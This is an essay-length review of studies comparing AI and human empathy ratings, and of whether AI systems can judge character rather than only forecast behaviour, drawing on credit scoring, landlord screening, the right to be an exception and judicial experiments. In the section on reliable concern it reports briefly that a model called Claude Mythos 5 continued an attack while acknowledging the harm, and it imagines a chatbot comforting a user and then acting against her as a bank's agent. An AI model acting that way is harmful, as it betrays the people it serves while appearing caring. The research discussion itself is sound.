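In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) compared GPT-4's replies with those of people. They wrote ten short first-person accounts for both to reply to, five of good experiences and five of bad ones. In two of their four experiments, the human replies came from members of the public whom a panel had picked as the most compassionate writers. In the other two, they came from five trained volunteers at the Distress Centres of Greater Toronto, a crisis helpline. Across the four experiments, 556 people recruited online rated the replies on a five-point scale.

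In the larger experiment with the volunteers, 247 raters gave GPT-4's replies an average of 4.08 and the volunteers' replies 3.47. Among raters who did not know who had written each reply, the gap was 0.83 points, and they preferred GPT-4's reply 74% of the time. When labels identified the writers, the gap was 0.38 points, and raters preferred GPT-4's reply 62% of the time. GPT-4's lead was larger for bad experiences than for good ones.

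This result doesn't show that GPT-4 would do better on a crisis line. The volunteers train for telephone calls, in which they can listen, ask questions and wait, but in the study they had to write a single reply. In a side comparison, raters found the volunteers' replies no more compassionate than those of the selected members of the public, so the training may not have helped much with this task. The study also included only five volunteers. The accounts described hypothetical people, so nobody could object that a reply had misread them.

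In medicine, researchers have at least used questions from real patients. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 comparisons from 2023 and 2024 and pooled the results of 13. On average, AI replies were rated 0.87 standard deviations higher for empathy than professionals' replies (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). If ratings follow a bell curve, the average AI reply would score above about 81% of the professionals' replies.

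That is a large effect, but the measurements behind it are weak. Fourteen of the 15 studies used an unvalidated scale, often a single question, and Howcroft and colleagues judged six of them to be at serious risk of bias. The pooled studies all tested old models, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The doctors did better in two studies, both in dermatology. In a study of plastic surgery, ChatGPT's full answers clearly beat the clinicians' answers but its brief ones did not, so part of the advantage may come from length.

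The raters in these studies were mostly clinicians, students, laypeople or other patients. In one study described in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, 64 patients rated answers to questions that other people had asked, and gave ChatGPT's answers 4.18 out of 5 for empathy and doctors' answers 2.70.

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, examined what raters might be responding to. They took 65 questions from a Reddit forum where doctors answer strangers for free, paired each with one doctor's answer and one ChatGPT answer, and asked 1,454 people to imagine being the patient. Separately, trained coders who did not know AI was involved scored the wording on a three-point scale. ChatGPT's answers validated the patient's feelings more (1.81 against 1.19). The doctors' answers seemed far more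 rushed (2.42 against 1.11), which is unsurprising for unpaid work. Both used equally little medical jargon.

Ruben and colleagues reprint an exchange that shows how a fluent reply can fail to address a patient's fear. A 28-year-old whose cardiologist was checking for a narrowed aorta had read that people who go untreated in infancy live to 35 on average, and was "freaking out". The doctor explained that the figure covers people who never get treatment, and added, "YOU are not a statistic." ChatGPT called the anxiety understandable, described the condition, recommended a thorough evaluation and suggested seeing a mental health professional, but did not mention the figure that had frightened the patient. The doctor had worked out what the patient was afraid of, but also listed stroke, heart failure and kidney disease as possible complications, and some readers would surely rate the doctor's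 answer lower for that.

### The effect of an "AI" label

Ruben and colleagues also varied what they told people about the writer, whoever the writer really was. These are the average empathy ratings on a five-point scale:

| What raters believed | ChatGPT wrote it | A doctor wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot wrote it | 3.30 | 2.33 |
| A doctor wrote it | 3.65 | 2.58 |

Ratings differed by about one point depending on who wrote the answer, and by about 0.3 depending on who people thought wrote it. Answers that ChatGPT wrote and people attributed to a doctor were rated highest.

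*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants, who described their own emotional experiences and received replies. AI wrote every reply, but the researchers attributed some to another person, so that only the label differed. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a person had written them. They saw less empathy in a reply if they suspected, without prompting, that the supposed person had used AI.

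The first of these studies found a modest effect of 0.34 standard deviations. In *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, a class project at Stanford, Zhao (2025) repeated the study with 272 participants and a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found an effect of 0.47. The original result therefore does not seem to depend on one model's style.

The label affects ratings of some kinds of empathy more than others. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* summarises a study in which Rubin and colleagues prompted the AI to emphasise understanding, shared feeling or care. Replies that emphasised understanding scored almost the same under either label. Replies that expressed shared feeling or care scored higher when participants thought they came from a person. Zhao found a similar pattern. People seem to accept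 that a program can recognise what they feel, but doubt that it shares the feeling or cares.

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) reports a weaker label effect. Across two experiments, 1,141 people rated advice on a possible break-up, half of it written by GPT-4 and half by humans. GPT-4's advice scored higher for quality, for recognising feelings and for wanting to help, but not for seeming to share the feelings. In the first experiment, the label made no statistically significant difference. In the second, which displayed the label more prominently, people who thought AI had written the advice rated it lower than those who thought humans had, with scores of 3.60 and 3.91 for quality and 3.08 and 3.41 for shared feeling.

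Festor and colleagues' results challenge the earlier findings less than the researchers think, because they counted a result as significant only at the 1% level, and many psychologists use 5%. In their first experiment, advice labelled as AI scored lower on average than advice labelled as human on all four measures, whether GPT-4 or a human had written it. A small penalty for the AI label fits that pattern better than no penalty. Their participants were also judging advice meant for someone else. Rubin's participants had told their own stories to someone they believed was reading them, so they had more to lose if nobody was.

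*AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review by Desmond Ong and colleagues, finds that people rate AI's language as more empathic than human language, but rate a text as less empathic when they think AI wrote it. It also reports that people still prefer human empathy, even when they have to wait for it.

### The person in distress as the judge

Only the person receiving a reply can know whether it fits their experience. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, asked people to describe a difficult situation they were facing and then rate the reply they received. AI's replies made them feel more heard than humans' replies did. AI was also better at detecting emotions, and recipients rated its replies as more accurate.

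This is the best evidence so far that a model can be accurate about a specific person's feelings, but the task is easier than Ickes's test, in which observers guess a person's unspoken thoughts. People who write to a chatbot about a difficult situation usually say how they feel or make it obvious, so a model will seem perceptive if it puts the same feeling into better words. Recipients' ratings of accuracy may also partly reflect gratitude, since it is hard to call a comforting message inaccurate.

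*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four experiments in which people chose whether to receive a reply from a person or from AI. In the first three, participants imagined themselves in situations such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died in his sleep. In the fourth, 148 people each described six situations from their own lives and made the choice for each one, knowing that they would later receive replies to some of them.

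Participants chose a reply from a person 58% of the time, and the other experiments gave similar figures. Yet they rated GPT-4o's replies about a quarter of a point higher than those by people on a seven-point scale, both for empathy and for making them feel heard, even though the replies were correctly labelled. The choices may have influenced the ratings, because participants saw an AI reply only when they had asked for one.

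The size of AI's lead depended on who wrote the human replies. It was more than 0.8 points when undergraduate research assistants wrote them, but only about 0.2 when Wenger and colleagues used replies from Ovsyannikova's crisis volunteers and selected members of the public. None of the human replies in the four experiments came from someone who knew the recipient. A friend who remembers the recipient's illness last year, for example, has information that neither GPT-4o nor a stranger has.

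The effects may also fade. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) caution that their experiments on emotional support dealt with minor everyday upsets and measured the outcome immediately. Most of the other experiments also involved a single reply. These experiments can show that people welcome a message when it arrives, but not whether they are better off a month later.

### Three views of what matters

*In praise of empathic AI* (2024), a short article by Inzlicht, Cameron, D'Cruz and Bloom, considers how expressions of empathy affect the recipient and does not argue about whether AI can have empathy. It argues that an expression of empathy does someone some good if it leaves them feeling understood and cared for, and that AI can produce such expressions at any hour without getting tired or avoiding strangers. Bloom and D'Cruz agree on this, although they disagree about the value of empathy in general.

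They add that in their own trials ChatGPT expressed empathy equally for different groups. Those trials were informal, and later models tend to blame women less than men in otherwise identical disputes, which is a reason to doubt that AI is impartial. But many lonely people have no one to talk to at two in the morning, and the main argument only requires AI to be better for lonely people than what they would otherwise get, even if it isn't perfectly impartial.

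Critics reply that the words are only part of what people want. Some say people also want shared feeling, which a system without emotions cannot offer. The psychologist Anat Perry, who worked with Rubin, has argued that empathy is valuable partly because the other person has to give something up, which shows recipients that they matter. A friend who sits up with you, for example, has chosen to lose sleep. Perry's colleague Ong adds that empathy between people builds a relationship they can both draw on later. A further objection concerns responsibility. According to *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication*, the philosopher Kreitmair distinguishes empathic expression from the mutual recognition and duties that belong to a clinical relationship.

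Wenger and colleagues found that people felt more heard when they thought the writer had made an effort, and that the link was generally stronger for human writers. This supports Perry. But participants also thought AI had made more effort than the humans had. A critic can say they were wrong, because a model gives up nothing it would rather keep when it writes a long reply. If so, the value of effort cannot lie only in how the recipient feels, since a mistaken belief in effort produces the same feeling. The critic then has to hold that being cared for matters in itself, apart from whether the recipient feels cared for.

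Many people seem to think compassion needs feeling. Few would be content to learn that a spouse's affection was a convincing performance. In one of Rubin's studies, some participants chose to wait for a person to read what they had written, even though they would get no reply. That choice is hard to explain with Inzlicht and colleagues' account, because the participants would receive no expression of empathy to benefit from.

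A third view is that compassion means reliably acting on concern for others, by noticing suffering, trying to relieve it, and continuing to try when that becomes inconvenient. Ovsyannikova and colleagues lean this way when they say that AI can express a form of compassion by giving active support, though it may not share anyone's suffering. On this view, the debt adviser who wants very much to help GH but feels none of her fear is compassionate.

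### When comfort and a person's good diverge

Suppose GH had written to a chatbot in 2016, while she was still with her partner. She explains that he looks after all the money, including her maternity pay, that she feels guilty for questioning it, and that she wants the arguments to stop. A soothing reply would tell her that many couples argue about money, that her guilt is understandable and that it is natural to want peace at home. She might well give it the highest rating. A better reply would also be kind, but it would ask whether she has any money she can access on her own, tell her that taking someone's whole income can be a form of abuse, and explain how to get help without her partner finding out. That might upset her, and she might rate it lower.

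Inzlicht and colleagues ask whether AI's expressions of empathy improve people's welfare, not just whether people feel heard, so the soothing reply is not necessarily the best one. They warn that unconditional empathy could abet harm, for example by validating someone's wish to exploit a partner. GH's partner could have written to the same chatbot about his stress and received an equally warm answer. Inzlicht and colleagues conclude that empathy needs moral discernment, and leave open whether AI has it. This is a large concession, because ratings of compassion do not measure discernment, and in GH's case a more discerning reply might even be rated less compassionate.

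Shared feeling would not have helped GH much either. A friend who feels her dread of another row might advise her to let the matter drop. Someone who can imagine her position and still see it from outside would help her more, which is why Coplan's definition of empathy requires self-other differentiation. Effort and choice would help somewhat more than shared feeling. A friend who tells her the truth risks a quarrel, and that risk gives GH a reason to take the friend seriously, whereas a chatbot risks nothing. But another friend might stay up all night assuring her that her partner means well, which would prove that GH matters to the friend but not that the friend is right.

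According to the Association for Psychological Science, the psychologist Mark Thornton explains why AI replies read so well by comparing them to the averaged guesses of a crowd at a livestock fair, which came closer to a cow's weight than most individual guesses did. A model trained on millions of human attempts at comfort leaves out the clumsiness of each one. But averaging removes errors only when people err in different directions. If most people who hear a story like GH's take it for an ordinary quarrel about money, a reply that combines theirs will be better written but make the same mistake.

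Defining compassion as reliable concern gives the most convincing verdict on this case, because the test is then what the reply does for GH. But the definition is harder to apply than it first appears. A leaflet on financial abuse in the maternity clinic might help her just as much, and nobody would call the leaflet compassionate. So the definition has to require that whatever helps her responds to her particular situation and keeps responding as it changes.

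A single reply cannot show that a model's concern is reliable. Claude Mythos 5 carried on with its attack even when its own answers acknowledged the harm. A model could likewise write GH a beautiful letter and, later the same day, register her default as her bank's agent. To test for reliable concern, researchers would have to do three things that the rating experiments do not: follow a system through weeks of dealings with the same people, include cases where helping them conflicts with its other instructions, and measure how those people fare.

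### Emotions inside a model

The argument about shared feeling is hard to settle because researchers can't look inside a model and find out whether it feels anything. They can use the same kind of linear probe that detects a character's beliefs to look for directions in a model's activations that correspond to fear, grief or anger. They can also steer a model towards an emotion, as *Sparks of Rationality* did with anger, and its judgements may become harsher. If they do, something in the model has some of the effects that anger has in a person.

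This leaves the question of feeling open for two reasons. The first is that a system can represent an emotion without having it. A model will predict the next word of a widow's letter better if it represents her grief, so the direction that a probe finds may stand for the grief of whoever is writing or being described. Similarly, a hospital chart does not feel the pain it records, even though a score of seven out of ten may lead a nurse to raise the patient's dose.

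Steering experiments go further than the chart because the emotion changes the model's own judgements, not only its description of somebody else. They establish that an internal state causes behaviour, but philosophers who accept every result can still disagree about whether that could ever be enough for feeling. Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is defined by what it does, would find the results relevant but thin. Fear in a person also holds attention, changes the body, affects memory and lasts after the danger has gone, and a push towards harsher verdicts covers little of this. Others hold that feeling requires a living body or a particular kind of physical process, so they would not be persuaded even if a model's internal states did everything that fear does.

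Asking a model whether it has feelings does not help us find out. Inzlicht and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT used words suggesting that it resonated with their feelings, but also stated that it cannot share feelings as humans do. Its training could produce both the warm words and the disclaimer, whether or not it felt anything.

Research on models' internal representations could contribute more to the third view of compassion, which does not depend on feeling. Suppose researchers found a signal in a model that rises when a user seems to be in danger. They could weaken it and see what changes. If GH's chatbot only became less gentle in tone, the signal would affect only its style. If it also stopped asking whether she had money of her own, or stopped telling her where to get help, the signal would also affect how it helped her.

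## Is forecasting behaviour the same as judging character?

D'Cruz and colleagues argue that no forecast can replace a judgement of character, and that AI systems can only forecast. They make a good case that the two tasks differ. Their view of what AI can do fits credit-scoring systems better than language models, which can read GH's letter and identify her excuse.

### Facts that predict and facts that excuse

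Developers train a scoring system to predict repayment accurately, so it gives weight to a fact about a borrower only if that fact improves its predictions. If people who missed payments in an abusive relationship turn out to pay reliably once they have left, a better system would disregard GH's default. If they go on missing payments, the default would keep its weight. Her partner's coercion excuses GH equally in both cases, because how other abused women later behaved cannot change what happened to her.

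A fact can also predict without excusing. D'Cruz and colleagues imagine a system that picks up that people in Tottenham, in north London, repay more reliably when the local football club, Spurs, is winning. This would improve the forecast, but nobody would accept a losing streak as an excuse for a missed payment. The two properties can therefore occur in any combination:

| | Predicts more missed payments | Does not predict more |
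|---|---|---|
| **Excuses** | Her partner still takes all her income | Her partner took it, but she has left him |
| **Does not excuse** | He gambles away his wages every month | He once spent the money on a holiday |

The woman whose partner still takes her income is a hard case for D'Cruz and colleagues, who call it "patently unjust" to lower someone's score when their circumstances excuse them. If a bank lends her money, her partner will probably take that too, leaving her deeper in debt. Refusing her the loan seems reasonable, and perhaps kind, as long as nobody concludes that she is unreliable.

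In practice people do draw that conclusion. Knowles, Richards and colleagues, including D'Cruz and Varshney, point out in *Humble Machines* (2022) that landlords, car insurers and employers also use credit scores, sometimes for jobs that involve no handling of money. Some people even treat a low score as a warning about a romantic partner. None of them can tell from the score why it is low. Knowles and colleagues compare this to the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining what people do by their disposition when their situation explains it better. The charge of injustice is most convincing here, where people use a forecast about loans to judge character.

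### The two airport cases

D'Cruz and colleagues use two everyday stories to show that you can't judge how trustworthy someone is from their record alone. In one, a friend promises to pick you up at the airport and doesn't appear. You later learn that the friend's partner had a severe allergic reaction and needed to get to hospital, which left no time to warn you. The friend broke the promise but is no less trustworthy. You would trust the friend less if they had left their partner in danger to pick you up.

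In the other story, the friend arrives on time only because a radio report that morning happened to mention airports. The friend had taken too little care to remember and would otherwise have forgotten. A record of kept and broken promises would show a failure for the first friend and a success for the second, which would be misleading about both.

A longer record would correct some of this. The forgetful friend will not hear a helpful radio report every time, and after twenty promised lifts the carelessness will show. Bad luck tends to average out too, unless it persists. Someone whose partner is chronically ill may repeatedly let friends down without being at fault, and each failure makes the record look worse. GH's three missed payments had one cause, so it would be a mistake to count them as three pieces of evidence about her character.

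Philosophers disagree about what trustworthiness is, but the stories count against relying on a bare record under either of the accounts that D'Cruz and colleagues discuss. Karen Jones holds that trustworthy people are competent and treat the fact that someone is counting on them as a compelling reason to act, although a stronger reason may outweigh it. Katherine Hawley holds that they avoid making commitments they cannot keep, which sometimes means saying no at the start. To apply either account, a judge has to know which reasons the person faced. People can also invent reasons, as D'Cruz and colleagues acknowledge, and observers who detect lies little better than chance will have trouble telling real reasons from invented ones.

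### How landlords treat blameless debt

A study of American landlords shows that some separate predicting whether a tenant will pay late from judging whether the tenant is to blame. The sociologists Barbara Kiviat and Hesu Yoon and the law professor Sara Sternberg Greene interviewed 88 people who rent out homes or screen tenants in Durham, North Carolina, and San Jose, California. According to Duke Law's *Professor Sara Sternberg Greene discusses the impact of negative records* (2025), screening companies told some large landlords that medical debt helped to predict who would pay rent late. The landlords still left it out of their algorithms, giving up some accuracy, because they thought people with medical debt had been unlucky and shouldn't have it held against them.

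So an automated system can take account of an excuse that does not improve its forecasts if people write the excuse into its rules. D'Cruz and colleagues accept this and imagine a credit-scoring system with an amnesty for victims of documented abuse. But they say the decision to add the amnesty has to come from someone with "normative competence", the ability to grasp which circumstances excuse people and why.

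Rules of this kind help only people whose mitigating circumstances someone anticipated. Kiviat, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, calls them "systematic exceptions", which landlords make for one category of person at a time. For example, landlords became more lenient about foreclosures once the public blamed the 2008 financial crisis on predatory lending. They remained suspicious of credit card debt, although, as Greene points out, people who fall ill often pay their medical bills by card. One large landlord rejected a parent of two whose debts came from an abusive relationship that had recently ended. The landlord's employee sympathised but believed that fair housing law required identical screening for everyone.

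Small landlords could ring applicants and ask what had happened. In his Jotwell review of the study, Ari Waldman notes that landlords who looked at the whole person were more willing to forgive even serious criminal records if the explanation persuaded them. Large landlords had to either always or never overlook a given type of blemish. They made no exception for blameless tenants with past evictions because the same exception would have let in the worst tenants. But discretion also favours applicants who can tell a sympathetic story, and it gives prejudiced landlords room to discriminate.

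### The right to be an exception

Landlords who made exceptions were doing applicants a favour, but *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) argues that people are entitled to something similar. Even if a rule is very accurate, a decision-maker should not presume that it fits a particular person. Before harming someone on the basis of the rule, the decision-maker must check carefully that the person is not an exception, and must take more care the greater the harm. Rules applied by people don't fit everyone either, but when a widely used screening algorithm misjudges an applicant, every employer that uses it will reject them.

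Cen and Raghavan ask decision-makers to assess the potential harm and then consider two properties of the rule: individualisation, which is how much relevant information about the person it uses, and uncertainty. Some uncertainty always remains, and more information can even increase it. A hospital that compares a patient with past patients of the same age, height and weight will find many matches, but if it also compares their height and weight in every year of their lives, it may find almost none. Other uncertainty is about the future. A college cannot know whom a new student will befriend or whether the student will take a part-time job. If it treated its forecast of the student's performance as certain, it would hold the student responsible for how earlier students performed. In their most extreme example, someone has to decide whether to confine a newborn for life because of a prediction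 that the child will commit murder. No facts available at birth could make that prediction certain enough to justify confinement.

A decision-maker can violate this right without making an error. When a judge refuses bail, nobody can find out whether the defendant would have come to court, but people can still examine whether the judge had good enough grounds. Cen and Raghavan also consider a rule that decides by tossing a coin, which wrongs even the defendants it happens to be right about. A careful decision may turn out badly without wronging anybody.

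The right would also shift the burden of proof. Cen and Raghavan discuss the case of Eric Loomis. A Wisconsin court sentenced him to six years in prison after consulting a risk score whose method was a trade secret. Loomis argued that this infringed his right to an individual sentence. The state's supreme court disagreed, partly because he could have denied or explained the information that went into the score. Under Cen and Raghavan's proposal, those who use a score would have to justify it first, and someone like Loomis could then contest their justification.

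The right to be an exception, as Cen and Raghavan define it, concerns whether a forecast fits someone, regardless of blame. GH's default predicts little about her and was not her fault, so she is an exception in both respects. The woman whose partner still takes her income is an exception only in that she is not to blame. A careful forecast would correctly show that she is likely to miss payments, so a lender could refuse her without violating this right. Kidder and colleagues extend the right to judgements of character, which would protect her from being judged irresponsible.

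### Three ways to understand a person

Kidder and colleagues distinguish three methods of working out what someone thinks and will do. *Correlational prediction* relies on how similar people have behaved. If a job candidate stopped working for two years, the judge looks at how other candidates with such gaps turned out. *Theory-based assessment* adds general principles about how mental states cause behaviour, such as the principle that people who feel responsible for a dying parent often put their careers second. *Empathy* uses the judge's own mind to simulate the candidate's position, starting from the candidate's history and feelings.

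They do not rank the methods. Each can be accurate, and empathy alone can make a judge too forgiving. But they say people can combine all three, whereas a language model has only the first, because it predicts words from patterns in text about other people.

To test what that enables a model to do, the researchers gave GPT-4 a case in which an employer had rejected a candidate because of a gap in employment. The candidate explained that they had spent the gap caring for a terminally ill parent, and the rest of the CV was appealing. GPT-4 replied that reconsidering would reflect well on the employer's values and that caring for someone develops useful skills, such as crisis management. It also raised possible drawbacks, including outdated skills and the need to treat candidates consistently. When they asked what it would do if it had to choose, it answered that "it would be prudent to lean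 towards reconsideration".

Given this answer, Kidder and colleagues concede that if the right to be an exception is only a right to present one's case and have its details considered, a sufficiently advanced language model could honour it. They say such a model could also make people feel heard.

The exchange is weak evidence that the details affected GPT-4's recommendation. *BiasLab* (2026) tested ten models on the claim that candidates with an employment gap do the job as well as those without one. All ten leaned towards agreeing with the claim, and most did so whether the researchers stated it or its opposite. According to the paper, no known published research establishes whether the claim is true. If models generally favour candidates with gaps, GPT-4 might have recommended this candidate whatever the reason for the gap.

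Kidder and colleagues offer a criterion that would settle this. They describe a lender who picks 0 or 1 at random and grants the loan on a 1. The lender may happen to approve an applicant who deserves an exception, but has not honoured that applicant's right, because the applicant's circumstances *played no causal role* in the decision. Researchers could test a language model for this by keeping the CV the same and changing the reason for the gap from a dying parent to a year of travel, a prison sentence for fraud or no reason at all. If the recommendation stayed the same, the dying parent played no causal role in it.

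### When a system can read the letter

D'Cruz and colleagues say that a machine learning system could become better at spotting excuses only if this improved its forecasts. That is true of a system trained on repayment records, but not of a language model, which learns from novels, judgments and advice columns where people argue about what excuses what. A language model can name GH's excuse because people in those texts name excuses like it, even if the excuse has no bearing on whether she will repay.

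There is also direct evidence that models make judgements of responsibility, which are not forecasts. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) compared people's and language models' ratings of how responsible patients are when their own behaviour harms their health. The models' ratings were close to people's, but the models refused to act on them when deciding about care. People rated patients who had stopped the harmful behaviour as still responsible for it, but less deserving of losing access to treatment. Some models followed this pattern closely, while others made a much larger allowance for having stopped.

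Whether a system forecasts behaviour or judges character therefore depends on what people train it and ask it to do, and the same letter can help its writer in one task and hurt her in the other. *When Words Sweat* (Netzer, Lemaire and Herzenstein, 2019) looked for signs of default in the text of loan requests. It analysed more than 120,000 requests on an online platform, according to the University of Delaware. Lenders had funded 19,446 of them, and 35% of those loans ended in default. Borrowers who defaulted were more likely to have mentioned hardship, their families, God and a need for help. According to Columbia Business School, these borrowers also used more explanatory words, such as "why" and "because", and more often mentioned trouble such as divorce or bankruptcy.

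These are averages, and many borrowers who mentioned a divorce will have repaid. Hardship may have caused the defaults, and borrowers were only reporting it. But a model trained on such data would probably give GH a lower score *because* she explained herself in her letter, even though the explanation counts in favour of her character.

Kidder and colleagues could reply that naming an excuse is still not the same as considering a person. This reply would rest partly on their claim that a language model assesses how well someone fits past data, while an empathic judge looks for what makes this person different. That now seems too simple a description of how models work, because researchers have found models that track what a particular character believes and rely on the passage that establishes that belief.

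The more modest claim that models respond unreliably to individual circumstances is harder to dismiss. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) varied how the narrators of moral conflicts presented themselves. Models tended to accept narrators' self-criticism and blame them more, but they treated self-justification with scepticism, and it backfired. Verdicts also shifted when the researchers retold the same conflict from another point of view.

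This is a problem for GH, because anyone who claims to be an exception has to justify herself. If she wrote that she should have opened her own bank account, a model might accept this and judge her to be at fault. If she wrote that her partner made this impossible, it might treat her explanation as an excuse. According to the study, self-criticism can contain new moral evidence as well as a change of tone, so some of the shifts may have been reasonable, but a change in point of view adds no such evidence. People may well have the same weaknesses, but a bank that wants to honour the right to be an exception could not rely on a model that has them.

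Another part of the reply, from Kidder and colleagues, is that a human judge can be in the person's presence and notice how someone who fits a pattern "on paper" differs from it. If this means reading faces, it doesn't help much, because people are so bad at it. A stronger argument is that a judge who meets GH can ask her questions. GH doesn't say in her letter whether she told the bank about her partner or whether anyone can confirm when she moved, and the answers might decide the case. But a language model can ask questions too, and many human decision-makers never meet the applicant.

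Whether the applicant gets a chance to be heard matters more. Credit agencies let people add a Notice of Correction of up to 200 words to their file. In 2022 Knowles and colleagues knew of no agency that processed these notices automatically, and warned that a notice could draw attention to the default it explains. A language model could read every notice, which would be an improvement where clerks read none.

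The last part of the reply is about respect, and greater accuracy would not answer it. Kidder and colleagues write that someone who pleads "Try to see things from my point of view!" is asking for an effort, and that refusing to make it dishonours that person whatever the verdict. Like the psychologist Anat Perry, they value the effort itself. Kidder, in *Can the Relationship Between Empathy and Trust Explain Our Distrust in AI?*, adds that the effort gives us a reason to trust the judge, much as we trust a friend's advice more when the friend has plainly thought about our situation rather than their own.

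Kidder cites an experiment by Jauernig, Uhl and Walkowitz (2022), in which participants preferred humans who used discretion in their moral judgements to algorithms that rigidly applied transparent principles. But people might like an algorithm better if it could depart from its principles for a good reason, as a language model can. The experiment shows that people dislike rigid judges, but not how much they mind a judge that is not human.

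A defender of language models can also say that a bank shows GH respect by choosing whichever method is most likely to recognise her excuse. If a tired clerk gives her file two minutes and misses it, it doesn't help her that the clerk is human. This seems the better answer when a home depends on the result. It does not refute Kidder and colleagues, who say that accuracy is crucial but no substitute for respect or care. They leave open whether being judged with empathy is valuable in itself or only for what it achieves.

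### The price of a wrongful refusal

Even a lender who cares only about forecasts has to decide how high a chance of repayment is high enough. That depends on how bad the lender considers each kind of mistake. Suppose a default costs *D*, refusing someone who would have repaid costs *W*, and correct decisions cost nothing. If an applicant's chance of repaying is *p*, granting the loan has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *D*, and refusing it has an expected cost of *p* × *W*. Granting is cheaper when

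*p* > *D* / (*D* + *W*)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the general form of this rule and notes that it can be rational to refuse a credit card payment that is most likely legitimate. Take 200 loan applicants who each have a 0.80 chance of repaying, so that about 160 would repay and 40 would default. A default costs 9 units:

| | Wrongful refusal costs 1 | Wrongful refusal costs 3 |
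|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 9 / 10 = 0.90 | 9 / 12 = 0.75 |
| Cost of refusing all 200 | 160 × 1 = 160 | 160 × 3 = 480 |
| Cost of accepting all 200 | 40 × 9 = 360 | 40 × 9 = 360 |
| Decision | Refuse all | Accept all |

The forecast and the bank's information about the applicants are the same in both columns, but changing a 1 to a 3 leads the bank to accept 160 people who would have repaid and whom it would otherwise have refused.

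The bank cannot determine from repayment data which number is right. Elkan points out that refusing a loan leaves a bank with the same cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so a wrongful refusal never appears in the accounts as a loss. At most the bank can estimate the profit it missed. The applicant may lose a home and may also feel insulted, but the bank's accounts don't include these harms. Knowles and colleagues argue that organisations underrate such harms and therefore build systems that are, in effect, distrustful. Raising *W* also causes harm. Somebody has to pay for the 40 defaults, probably other borrowers through higher interest, and the 40 people who default end up with a bad credit record.

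Neither column separates trustworthy applicants from untrustworthy ones. Some of the 40 will default because they fall ill or a partner takes their wages, and some of the 160 will repay only because they get lucky, like the friend who heard the radio. An applicant whom the bank refuses at 0.80 will still tend to take the refusal to mean that the bank does not trust them.

### How distrust feeds itself

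A bank that refuses all 200 applicants collects no evidence about whether they would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Suppose the true figure was 0.95 rather than the estimated 0.80. Then 190 of the applicants would have repaid, and the bank should have accepted all 200 even with the threshold at 0.90. The bank can't discover this from its own records, which contain only the people it accepted, so the next model it trains on them may well have the same error.

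A developer who expected most applicants to be honest would take too many refusals as a warning. Knowles and colleagues describe what can happen when officials expect the opposite. Indiana automated its welfare decisions to cut waste and fraud, and officials who believed that many claimants were cheating saw a high number of rejections as success. The system could treat a single missing signature as a "failure to cooperate", and thousands of people lost benefits to which they were entitled.

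Refusals also affect decisions that other organisations make. Someone turned away by a landlord may have to live in a poorer district, and the next system may count the postcode against them. Someone who has been out of work for six months because nobody would hire them joins the "long-term unemployed", a category that some employers screen out. Each system uses the last one's decision as information about the person, without the circumstances that explain it. GH's low score kept her from buying a home, and some systems treat home ownership as a sign of responsibility.

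D'Cruz and colleagues think distrust can also change people. They cite experiments by Slepian and Ames in which strangers' judgements of a person's face predicted how honestly that person behaved in a game. The person's own expectations explained the link: people who expected others to distrust them were less honest. Playing a game is very different from applying for credit, and Knowles and colleagues say only that repeated rejection by AI systems might demoralise people in this way. The loss of evidence about refused applicants is much more certain, because it follows from how lenders collect their data.

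A forecast can also come true because someone acts on it. If GH's score keeps her in expensive rented accommodation, she has less money left and is more likely to miss a payment. If she does, the lender who refused her can say the score was right. D'Cruz and colleagues would prefer to use forecasts to find out what help works, such as taxi vouchers or text reminders for defendants who might otherwise miss a court date. A court can offer such help without judging the defendant's character.

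## How do AI systems treat sympathy and character in legal cases?

A bank can decide how much weight to give GH's explanation. Judges have less freedom, because the law largely settles when a person's character or suffering may affect the outcome. A sentencer in a capital case must be free to consider both, but a judge hearing an appeal on a point of law should normally ignore them. An AI system that ignores sympathy may therefore follow the law when deciding an appeal but break it in capital sentencing. American judges swear oaths that require them to put aside their feelings about the parties, according to *Heart Versus Head* (2015). The best-known experiment used a case in which the defendant's likeability should have made no difference.

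### The war-crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 31 US federal judges (32 by the original paper's count) a slightly altered version of a real appeal from the international war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They wrote new briefs (the two sides' written arguments) about a single, easily understood legal question. Each judge had 55 minutes to decide whether to uphold the lower court's decision against the defendant.

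There were four versions of the file, and each judge saw only one. The defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, in ways that had no bearing on the legal question. An earlier decision, or precedent, either supported the lower court or counted against it. A strict formalist and a judge who follows sympathy alone would disagree in only two of the four versions:

| | Precedent supports the lower court | Precedent counts against it |
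|---|---|---|
| **Unsympathetic defendant** | Both uphold | Formalist overturns, the other upholds |
| **Sympathetic defendant** | Formalist upholds, the other overturns | Both overturn |

The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant. The rates at which judges upheld the decisions against the two defendants differed by 45 percent, which is about seven judges in a group of sixteen if it means percentage points. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's characteristics, so anyone who read only those reasons would have taken the judges for formalists.

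In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), Spamann and Klöhn compared the judges with 91 students from elite American law schools who had decided the same appeal. Unlike the judges, the students followed the precedent and were little influenced by the defendant's character.

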